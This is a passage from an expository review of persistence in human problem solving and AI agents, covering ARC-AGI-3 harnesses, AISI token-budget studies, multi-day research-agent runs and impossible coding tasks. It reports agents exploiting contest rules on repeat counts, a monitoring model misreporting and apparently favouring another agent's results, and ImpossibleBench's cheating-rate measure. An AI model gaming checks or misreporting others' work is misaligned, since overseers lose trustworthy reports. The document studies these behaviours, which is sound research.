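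The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Payne and Duggan's participants knew the odds that a puzzle was unsolvable. Coldren's students chose between two shapes, which takes little effort, and chance successes may have made them think they were making progress. They were also limited to 64 trials, so we don't know how long they would have continued.

### Accepting a less certain answer

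People can stop working on a problem by solving it, giving up, or submitting an answer that is probably wrong. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, explains the last of these with the diminishing criterion model. As people work on a problem, they become more confident in their best answer and require less confidence to submit it. They stop when their confidence reaches the level they require.

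To test the model, Ackerman gave 44 students sets of three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for a fourth word that goes with each ("apple"). The students rated their confidence after three seconds and then every 15 seconds. Confidence rose as they worked, but the answers that took longest ended with the lowest confidence. Half the students could also choose "don't know". This group kept working when their initial confidence averaged 33% on their second-fastest quarter of problems, but submitted answers at the same average confidence on their slowest quarter. The "don't know" option shortened the average response from 41.6 to 29.0 seconds, a difference of about one standard deviation, but did not stop people from submitting doubtful answers. The pattern also appeared in a second experiment, in which 40 students solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

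Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, later added a minimum confidence level to the model, below which people give up before using all the time they would otherwise allow. The evidence comes from three experiments in which 596 participants solved word analogies or answered general-knowledge questions. On the analogies, the correlation between time and confidence in submitted answers averaged between −0.29 and −0.46 in the groups that could opt out. On the general-knowledge questions, the correlation was close to zero, so the required confidence does not fall over time on every kind of task.

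The floor seemed to stay the same however long people had worked. Ackerman found no sign that it dropped over time, as it should have if people hated to waste effort they had already spent. But the data could not rule out a modest change, since the statistical test counted correlations as large as 0.3 as equivalent to zero. Participants also had to give an answer and rate their confidence before they could opt out, so opting out was not the same as simply walking away.

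One group in the 2026 experiments started with a 60-pence bonus, lost four pence for each wrong answer, and earned nothing for correct ones. The best strategy was to opt out of every problem immediately, but only one of 63 people did. The group opted out of 23% of problems, compared with 12% under ordinary incentives. People may have wanted to solve the puzzles, a motive that a rule based on money leaves out.

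### Expecting too little from further work

People can also stop too early because they underestimate how much they would achieve by continuing. Lucas and Nordgren asked 24 students to spend ten minutes thinking of original things to eat or drink at Thanksgiving. The students produced about 22 ideas each and predicted they would think of 10 more in another ten minutes, but they produced 15. The average underestimate was three quarters of the standard deviation of the individual errors (d = 0.75). Independent raters judged the later ideas slightly more original, scoring them 1.88 on a three-point scale compared with 1.76 for the earlier ones.

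The students correctly predicted that ideas would come more slowly, but they overestimated the drop. In a larger study with 647 participants, people underestimated their later output more on three creative tasks (d = 0.58) than on three routine ones (d = 0.19). On three-word puzzles like Ackerman's, people predicted they would find 6.3 more solutions and found 8.7 (d = 0.52), while their predictions for arithmetic problems were about right.

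Lucas and Nordgren think that creative work feels difficult even when it is going well, and that people take the difficulty as a sign that they will produce little more. In the three-word puzzles, people who found the work harder underestimated their later output more, but the correlation was only 0.25. For arithmetic it was 0.04, and the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant. The explanation is plausible, but this study supports it only weakly. The findings also don't show that everyone should persist longer. Most of the tasks counted ideas or solutions, so every extra one was a gain, but a person stuck on a single problem may get nothing from another hour.

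### Limits that also restrain people

The risk of breaking a rule grows with the number of attempts, so anything that makes people stop early also makes them less likely to break one. None of these experiments measured that effect, and they support some of the proposed limits on human search better than others.

The clearest limit on human search is how few possibilities people can work through. In one of Lucas and Nordgren's tasks, participants made words of two to five letters from a set of seven letters. There are 3,612 possible arrangements, and the researchers note that most people lack the mental endurance to check them all. They have to wait for words to occur to them.

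Time can also affect whether people give up. Coldren's students quit more often when time demands changed. But time pressure can make people work faster without making them give up more often. When Ackerman paid a bonus for speed, the average time per analogy fell from 13.9 to 11.0 seconds, and people opted out of about 12% of problems with or without the bonus.

Fatigue seems likely to limit how long people search, but puzzles that take a minute or so hardly test this. Fatigue may even help people get past an impasse. DeCaro and Van Stockum (2018) argue that using up some self-control may foster insight.

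The evidence on social norms is also thin. Ackerman expected people to opt out more readily if the button said "skip" than if it made them admit "I don't know", but the rates were 14.8% and 12.8%, with no reliable difference. The participants were anonymous and online, so we can infer little from this about an employee who has to report a failure to a manager. On the general-knowledge questions, people chose "don't know" 41% of the time when they could opt out that way, but asked for help only 17% of the time when help was offered instead. Help cost a penny, which may account for the gap. In anagram experiments reported in *On the prospect of knowing*, Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017) found that people could become less persistent when they knew they would receive the solutions after giving up.

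People can also question whether the task itself is wrong, but they may need a reason to suspect it first. When Payne and Duggan's participants knew the odds that a puzzle was unsolvable, they took those odds into account. Most of Coldren's students kept working on a problem that had no answer. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### People who persist for years

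Most of these experiments lasted minutes. Kellogg Insight (2016) cautions that Lucas and Nordgren's results may not apply to work that lasts hours, days or weeks. Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov also applied the diminishing criterion model to real web searches in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*. This provides some evidence for the model from outside the laboratory, but those searches are short tasks too.

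The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before announcing a proof in 1993, then spent more than a year repairing a gap in it. A falling standard of confidence does not explain this well, because a proof with a gap is invalid however long it took. Payne and Duggan's rule could explain it if he valued the result enormously, or if he enjoyed the work so much that he hardly minded the effort. But nobody measured those values, and the rule can fit almost any amount of persistence if they are chosen to match.

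Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament looks more like trial and error. Lucas and Nordgren report that he tried over 1,600 materials, including hairs from a friend's beard. They also cite a study of classical composers in which the best predictor of whether a composer wrote a high-quality piece was how many pieces they wrote in total. We would expect this if each piece had some chance of being good, though better composers may also have had more opportunities to keep composing. Edison and Wiles are famous because they succeeded. Other people may have worked just as long without success, and we can't tell from the famous cases how many did.

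## People and agents set the same tasks

To show how an agent's search differs from a human one, experiments need to give people and agents the same tasks and use a common measure of how much each side tried. METR ran an early comparison of this kind in 2024, called RE-Bench, in which human experts and AI agents worked on the same research-engineering problems for equal amounts of time. The agents were ahead after two hours, but the people were ahead when both had longer.

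That result suggested that agents gained less from additional time than experts did. But agents usually work several times faster than people, so they can make more attempts in the same time. The agents may have led early because they had better ideas or because they had tried more ideas. The agents tested are also about two years old. Newer tests count moves or tokens instead of hours, and their results are quite different.

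### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. No text explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work out both and then win, over several levels that build on each other.

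According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each one, not that an ordinary person could solve them all. Many people gave up early. Failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes for each game. They earned a fixed fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they solved, so they could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one.

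An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs. If a is the number of actions the agent takes on a level and h is the human baseline, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

The baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level (the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people completed it). If h is 10, an agent that needs 20 actions scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last one makes up a third of the score. An agent that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for slow play on another level but not for failing to finish one.

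The baseline excludes everyone who failed the level, so it is a harder standard than an average person's play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This saves money and barely changes the scores, because a level solved right at that limit earns 4%. But it hides the effect of persistence, since an agent that would have solved a level after fifty times the human number of moves gets the same zero as one that never would have.

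### From under 1% to 100%

The best models went from almost nothing to a full score in eight months.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
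| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Scores did not rise steadily. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.43% and 0.18%, below the best score from March. Cheaper and smaller models are still near the bottom. In October, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of non-interactive puzzles, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%.

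Astra's two results came out together and used the same model and games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort too, but this hardly matters, since at maximum effort Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

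OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Since the model and the games stayed the same, memory is very likely the cause. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the finding. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the one that preserved its reasoning.

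An agent's transcript can be long because the agent forgets its earlier conclusions and has to reach them again. A reader who counts the steps may mistake this for determination.

In the standard harness, Astra generally scored higher with more reasoning effort, from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. But with reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, twice its result at the low setting. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning works through more of the problem in its notes, which the standard harness keeps.

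Whether a comparison between models is fair also depends on the harness. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as did the technology site TNW before it corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%. If the scores from October and November come from harnesses that preserve reasoning, they equal Astra's September result and do not show further progress.

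Other harnesses have produced even larger jumps. Strands Agents, which makes an agent toolkit, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. Such claims call for caution because a harness may contain much of its designers' own insight into particular games. In ARC Prize's early trials, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

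### Finding hidden rules by experiment

In 2025 people still did better than agents on a related kind of task. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had people and agents discover hidden rules in three environments. In one, the player walks around a grid where five letters change the score according to those rules. One letter, for example, adds two points if the player's step count is divisible by three and otherwise takes one away. In another, the player enters pairs of letter sequences and has to infer five transformations from the output. The third is a laboratory for breeding alien organisms with three copies of every gene. At the end the player describes the rules, and a language model marks the description out of 100.

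The 33 human participants averaged 26.52 points, while the best of the five models averaged 14.33. The human average was also low, so the problems were hard for people too. Participants had the same tools as the agents and could submit their answer whenever they felt confident. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, all now more than a year old.

Luo and colleagues also report that agents made more tool calls and scored worse as the task grew longer. They tested this with one model, GLM-4.5, in the grid game, by raising the number of hidden rules from one to five. The last column of the table shows the score multiplied by the number of rules.

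| Hidden rules | Average tool calls | Score (share of possible points) | Rules found per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 34.4% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 70 | 14.1% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 84 | 9.4% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 87 | 7.0% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 88 | 5.6% | 0.28 |

The agent found about 0.3 rules per run however many there were, so its percentage fell as the number of rules grew. An agent that finds a single rule only a third of the time clearly has trouble with individual rules, so it is hard to agree with Luo and colleagues that the length of the task holds agents back more than the difficulty of the individual rules. The experiment does show that nearly twice as many tool calls brought no additional discoveries.

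Allowing more steps did not help much either. Luo and colleagues let GLM-4.5 take between 25 and 150 steps, with 32 runs at each limit. In the grid game, the average score peaked at 7.30 points with 125 steps and dropped to 6.56 with 150. They attribute such declines to agents being overwhelmed by information. But each rule is worth 20 points, so this drop is little more than one rule across all 32 runs and may well be chance.

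The transcripts are better evidence that something went wrong. Some agents kept to an early assumption or habit, much as people in Luchins's experiments kept using a familiar method. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 crossed a blue organism with a white one, wrote a note, looked up the offspring, and then repeated this for dozens of steps with nearly identical notes. Luo and colleagues call this in-context locking. As further support, they found that GLM-4.5's word choice became more predictable during a run. That fits locking, but an agent that was rightly becoming surer of its answer would show the same trend.

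Extra steps could be useless even without such a loop. When DeepSeek-V3 could decide when to finish, it cut its average tool calls in the breeding laboratory from 71 to 12, and its score rose slightly.

Memory limits may also have contributed. The harness discarded the oldest messages once there were more than 200, and GLM-4.5 averaged between about 180 and 350 tool calls in the tests with the highest limits, so those runs would have lost their earliest observations. Luo and colleagues got better results by clearing the history when it neared the limit and having the agent reread its own notes.

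These results are probably weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Players must also discover rules by experiment in ARC-AGI-3, where top scores have since risen from under 1% to 100%. Only new runs in the UltraHorizon environments would show whether people still lead there.

### What a larger token budget buys

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much agents gain from working longer. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI gave agents hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allow. Models from November 2025 kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little, and about 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any run succeeded.

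Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens thus helped about as much as going from one to two million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens. Even at the 50-million limit, runs cost only about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60.

AISI and Irregular also tracked cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, it first fell as the budget grew, then rose. Past the low point, more of the money goes to runs that have already made a fatal error or cannot solve the problem at any budget. An evaluator can stop raising the budget at the low point, even without knowing which tasks are solvable.

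A second study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, covered other fields. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, performance rose by about 22% with a limit of five million tokens. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. This agrees with the repeated-sampling experiments, in which more attempts helped little without a way to recognise the right answer.

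Time horizons also depend on how many tokens testers let an agent use. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models' 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the measured rise in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

For each of 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed. Tokens rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied widely. AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is far steeper than the fitted curve, because it implies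 about a million times as many tokens for a 40-hour week as for a minute, when the week is only 2,400 times as long.

If tokens were the only limit, an exponent of 1 or less would mean that agents with twenty times the budget could complete tasks at least twenty times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so agents must fail many long tasks for other reasons. A small budget can still rule out success. No model could break into one simulated network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

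AISI uses people in its studies only to estimate how long each task takes. The studies show that newer agents gain more from persistence than older ones, but not whether an expert given several more days would have gained even more.

### More attempts or better ones

These results could mean that agents make up for weaker ideas with more attempts, or that the newest agents need fewer attempts as well.

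The first reading fits the early history of ARC-AGI-3. In a contest with preview games in the summer of 2025, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture won, and a program that mapped the states it had reached came second. Both explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. They scored 12.58% and 6.71% on three hidden games. In March 2026, language models that reasoned about every move scored under 1%. The games were different, so the comparison is loose, but plain search seems to have worked better than reasoning for a while.

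GPT-6 Astra's moves support the second reading. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected agents to need considerably more exploration than people even after the agents learned to solve the games. It now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

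But an agent that makes fewer moves can still make as many attempts, because the score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring penalizes exploratory moves quadratically but does not penalize internal computation. An agent can try a hundred plans in its reasoning and carry out the best one. Astra did something like this when another harness let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, plan combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. A route-finding program can test thousands of routes without making a move in the game.

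The 96% figure comes from a different setup, where the evidence for hidden trial and error is weaker. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off. It may have worked some things out in its visible replies, but a long search through discarded plans seems unlikely to explain most of that score.

The comparison is also flawed on the human side, because players earned money for finishing games, not for saving moves. With a time limit and no scratch pad, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. People would probably waste fewer moves if they lost money for each one, just as higher penalties reduced illegal moves in the river-crossing puzzles. Astra used a great deal of computation. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before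 bonuses.

The token studies give some support to both readings. Agents solve some tasks only after ten million tokens, which shows that sheer persistence still helps. But token use grows more slowly with task length than it would under blind search. If every step of a task offered ten options and the agent learned nothing until the end, doubling the number of steps would square the number of sequences to try, for example from 1,000 for three steps to a million for six. AISI found that when the human time for a task doubled, the fewest tokens used in a successful run at most about doubled, so those agents must have been learning along the way. AISI also found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, although they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

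Prior knowledge could explain why an agent needs few attempts. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Language and Experience*, using video games in which each fatal mistake used up one of 15 lives. They compared 120 people with a computer model that keeps 20 candidate versions of the rules and favours actions for which those versions predict different outcomes, so that each attempt helps show which versions are wrong. With written advice from an earlier player, both the people and the model made fewer risky moves and reached key discoveries sooner.

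A language model's training may work like a very large supply of such advice. ARC Prize tried to limit this by making its private games different from existing games and from the public set. But *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate many similar tasks and train on them, and suggests that this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour code for those tests' puzzles without being told it. If the 2026 models had similar practice, Astra used few moves partly because of attempts it made during training, while the people it outplayed were seeing this kind of game for the first time.

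## Records of agents working on research problems for days

The puzzle games and hacking exercises had solutions that someone had already found. In research, nobody knows in advance whether an idea will work or whether any good ideas are left, so an agent also has to judge when to change direction or stop. The most detailed records of agents doing research for days or weeks come from machine learning, where a computer can score each attempt.

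### One agent, ten weeks

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave a single language model the whole job of improving an image-recognition program. The program was an unusual kind of transformer, the design behind most language models. Ordinary image transformers compare different places in a picture, but this one could compare only channels, the separate maps of features that the network computes over the whole picture. Most published advice doesn't fit that restriction, so the agent couldn't just copy an existing method.

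The agent tested one idea at a time. It read its research log, wrote down a proposed change and the reason for it, edited the program, submitted a training run to a shared computer cluster, and waited. The agent kept the change if the new version was more accurate than the best so far, and undid it otherwise. The project took about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of computing on graphics chips. The agent recorded 117 numbered ideas and kept about 35.

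The agent worked through three image datasets, CIFAR-10 (10 categories), CIFAR-100 (100) and ImageNet (1,000). On CIFAR-10, Safdar and Saadeldin tracked how many changes the agent kept and how much each one helped.

| Experiments | Share kept | Average gain per kept change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 |
| 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 |
| 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 |
| 43–67 | 38% | 0.19 |

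Accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. Four fifths of the gain came from the first change, which added a feed-forward layer, a standard component of transformers. Experiments 14 to 42 together added only about one percentage point.

Safdar and Saadeldin think the agent had no way to notice that it had exhausted one kind of idea. But any search that finds the largest improvement first will slow down afterwards, and a program that is already 95% accurate has little room to improve. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open how much of a later plateau on CIFAR-100 was due to the problem and how much to the agent's caution.

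After experiment 42, the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and explicitly permitted it to change the program's code as well as its settings. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. The agent kept more of its changes than it had during the plateau, but the average gain was about the same. The researchers changed the instructions and the tools at the same time, so readers can't tell from the record which of them helped.

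### Staying close to what worked

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, every proposal built on the best design so far, and the agent never returned to a discarded design. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this mainly to their own rule of keeping a change only if it helped immediately. Someone who follows such a rule in the jug puzzle gets stuck at four litres. The rule also misses any pair of changes that help together but each do harm alone.

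Safdar and Saadeldin attribute other habits to the agent itself. It preferred variations on its latest success and ignored several directions suggested in the instructions, such as training the network to imitate a larger one. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to a few well-known papers. After a bold idea failed, it made several cautious proposals in a row, although the instructions allowed another bold one. Safdar and Saadeldin judged which habits came from the rule and which from the agent by reading one log, and did not run the same agent under a different rule.

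At the end of the project, the agent found a change that raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.26 points, then tried five narrow variations on it, which all failed. The agent repeatedly recognised the problem in its notes, and once called for a move to "a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. When it eventually tried a different design, that also failed. Someone reading only the notes would have expected the agent to change direction much sooner.

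The agent also carried choices from small experiments into larger ones without checking them. Mixup, a method that trains a network on blends of two pictures, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 on CIFAR-100 with a network almost four times as large. Another choice raised accuracy by 0.46 points on the smaller task and lowered it by 0.60 on the larger one. The agent retested such choices only after the researchers told it to retune. Some of the reversals may have other causes, because the researchers also changed how they trained and scored the networks between stages.

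Luck is another possible cause. The instructions suggested repeating experiments from different random starting points, but the agent never proposed this on its own. Some of the changes it kept brought only tiny gains. A gain of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 is 12 more images classified correctly out of the 10,000 in the test set, so a few of the kept changes may have done nothing. The improvement on ImageNet also came with a network about 20% larger, which could explain it.

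The agent chose every experiment, but people shaped the search at nine points. Before the ImageNet stage, for instance, they gave it five example directions, and it tried a version of each.

### Hundreds of five-minute experiments

Faster experiments allow a much broader search. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes autoresearch, a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built to improve the training of a small language model. Karpathy's instructions set out the goal, what the agent must not change, and when it should stop and report. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. To check them, Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster.

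According to the Garry's List article *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, each experiment in autoresearch trains a model for exactly five minutes and scores it on how well it predicts text, so very different changes can be compared. The time limit also favours changes that improve the score quickly, so the test on a larger model was an important check.

Twenty improvements are more than luck alone would probably produce. Suppose none of the 700 changes had any effect, and the agent kept each one that happened to beat the best score so far. The k-th score in a random sequence has a 1/k chance of being the best yet. Counting the starting score as the first, the expected number of false improvements is

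1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

A few of the 20 could therefore be worthless even though the whole set works, and testing them all together would not reveal which.

Some critics said Karpathy had largely rediscovered AutoML, older methods that automatically try random or evolving variations. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments. If he is right, agents should do more than adjust settings, and a public contest gives some evidence on whether they do.

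### Ten thousand runs in a public contest

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model efficiently. One version fixes the model and the data, and entrants change the training method to reach a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company, an AI developer, had two agents work on this problem. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5.

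The agents made about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, and each of the two agents' final recipes combined roughly ten or more methods and settings. Both agents had to repeat their best recipes enough times to pass a statistical test. Removing components that turned out to be harmful improved Claude Code's result by about 20 steps. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing, but also to stop them from breaking the contest's rules or concentrating too much on one method.

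The agents were good at combining and tuning known methods, but neither improved on the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. OpenAI points out that Claude's record entry used a training schedule found by OpenAI's long-running model, which had posted it publicly without permission. A 2,990-step entry, apparently the human record that Claude beat, credits the same schedule. The contest therefore doesn't cleanly compare agents with people.

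The two agents also differed greatly in persistence. Claude Code repeatedly decided that it had run out of options and waited for directions, despite instructions to keep working. It spent about 22 hours of its first run idle. Codex hardly ever stopped, but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Claude Code still got the better result, and one of its stops helped: after people restarted it, it looked up the latest public entries and found a method that became part of its record. The difference in persistence could come from the models, the software around them, or both.

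### What better searchers do differently

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger experiment with 153 runs by 18 models. These agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry had a claimed result of 2,600 steps. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the best human entry, while GPT-5.5 closed only 8%.

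Fable reduced the number of steps needed by 280 in its first day and by another 284 over almost eight more days, a much lower daily rate. Part of its lead over other models came from the extra time. After one day it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the typical 54-step difference between two runs of the same model. Opus 5's best run ended after about three days, while Fable's continued for nearly nine.

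The results also come from selected runs, since Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after a day. But for each record, the agent had to train its recipe eight times from random starting points that it couldn't choose, and the average had to beat the target by a margin that a recipe would reach by luck about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect added this requirement because agents in earlier runs had exploited their freedom to decide how many repeats to count.

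Almost every model found the same winning ideas, which were all similar to published methods. The models differed more in how they tested ideas. Weaker models rejected a whole approach after one poor result, or took a crash caused by their own bug as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 lost a useful method twice in this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments three times, and ran the full eight repeats only when the result looked promising.

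The stronger models also retested ideas that had failed, because those ideas might help now that the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tested. Fable tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately and found some that improved them together. The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's project could not keep such a pair, because it followed a rule to undo the first harmful change before trying the next.

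Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that, in their project, the workflow mattered at least as much as the model's ability. Prime Intellect's results seem to suggest that the model matters more. Kimi K3's best runs in two different harnesses reached 2,930 and 2,974 steps, a difference within the usual variation between runs, while different models under the same contest rules finished hundreds of steps apart. However, both harnesses let the model go back and retest old ideas, and a model's ability may make little difference without that freedom. Running strong and weak models with and without the keep-or-undo rule would test this.

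The starting point and the rules also affect how impressive an agent looks. Prime Intellect cites another test based on the speedrun, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents worked for about 2.7 days without internet access and recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

### A mathematical proof

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its long-running model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n.

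OpenAI's later account of the model's safety problems omits how many approaches the model tried on the conjecture, what people contributed, and how mathematicians checked the argument. The result therefore provides much less evidence about how agents search than the speedrun does.

The number of failed attempts matters less for a proof than for a training recipe. The best of 10,000 noisy scores probably overstates how good the recipe is, but a valid proof is valid no matter how many attempts came before it. Proofs can be harder to find, though, because a failed proof may give the agent no sign of whether it has moved slightly closer to the goal, while a training run gives it a score. If the model made many attempts, it must have needed some other way to judge which partial ideas were worth pursuing.

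### When the score is weak

Karpathy says agents can work in this way on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute. Efficient scoring lets an agent make more attempts, but the score also has to reflect what people want.

A substitute can mislead an agent even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. In the speedrun, Codex sometimes ended training runs before the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, had finished falling. A method that would have caught up near the end could therefore look like a failure. Prime Intellect also found that agents sometimes tested a new method without adjusting the learning rate to suit it, and so probably abandoned some good ideas too early. More attempts don't correct this kind of error, because the agent repeats it each time.

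Many research questions have no automatic score. In the two projects that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents could write the code and run the experiments, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Two projects are too few to show whether the missing score was the reason. The agents may also have lacked judgement that a better score could not have supplied.

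Agents can be poor judges of each other's work too. Prime Intellect had a Claude model monitor the speedrun, and it reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. Claude explained that Codex had not formally saved the better run, although Claude had counted unsaved runs by Opus in the same report. Claude also claimed that Codex had never repeated certain experiments from different starting points, but withdrew the claim when people challenged it. Prime Intellect calls its evidence of this favouritism impressionistic, but the errors could have misled anyone who relied on the monitor instead of the scores.

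### Why the runs are long, and which ones people see

These records show what agents do when people want them to continue. In the August experiment, Prime Intellect's opening instruction included the words "never stop, never ask for input", and the harness sent the instruction again when a model got stuck. A run of several days under that instruction is weak evidence of how long the model would have continued if it could choose when to stop.

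Training can also lengthen runs. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce research papers, using thousands of long runs by a stronger model. The average run grew from 115 turns to 733, and the average score rose from 38.6 to 55.9. This supports the idea that developers can train a model to persist, but the model also learned research skills from the same examples, so the longer runs may not be the only reason for the higher score.

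Public records probably overstate how often long searches succeed. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, gained 19% in performance from 37 overnight experiments, a figure that comes from Lütke's own post. Someone whose agent found nothing overnight has less reason to post. OpenAI and Prime Intellect also have a commercial interest in capable agents. Prime Intellect partly offsets this by publishing its logs and failed ideas, so outsiders can check its account.

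Safdar and Saadeldin describe many of their agent's failures, but their evidence comes from one run on one problem. No human researcher worked on the same problem with the same computing budget, so the project can't show whether a person would have escaped the plateau sooner.

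## Experiments in which the intended route is blocked

If a task can only be passed or failed, and no proper solution can pass, an agent must either give up or break a rule. A research agent that runs out of good ideas, by contrast, can still report its best result so far. Researchers have built pass-or-fail tasks with no proper solution on purpose and, a few times, by mistake.

### Coding tasks that contradict their tests

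In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written descriptions. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test only accepts 3. A program can therefore pass only by violating the description, so Zhong and colleagues treat an agent's pass rate as its cheating rate.

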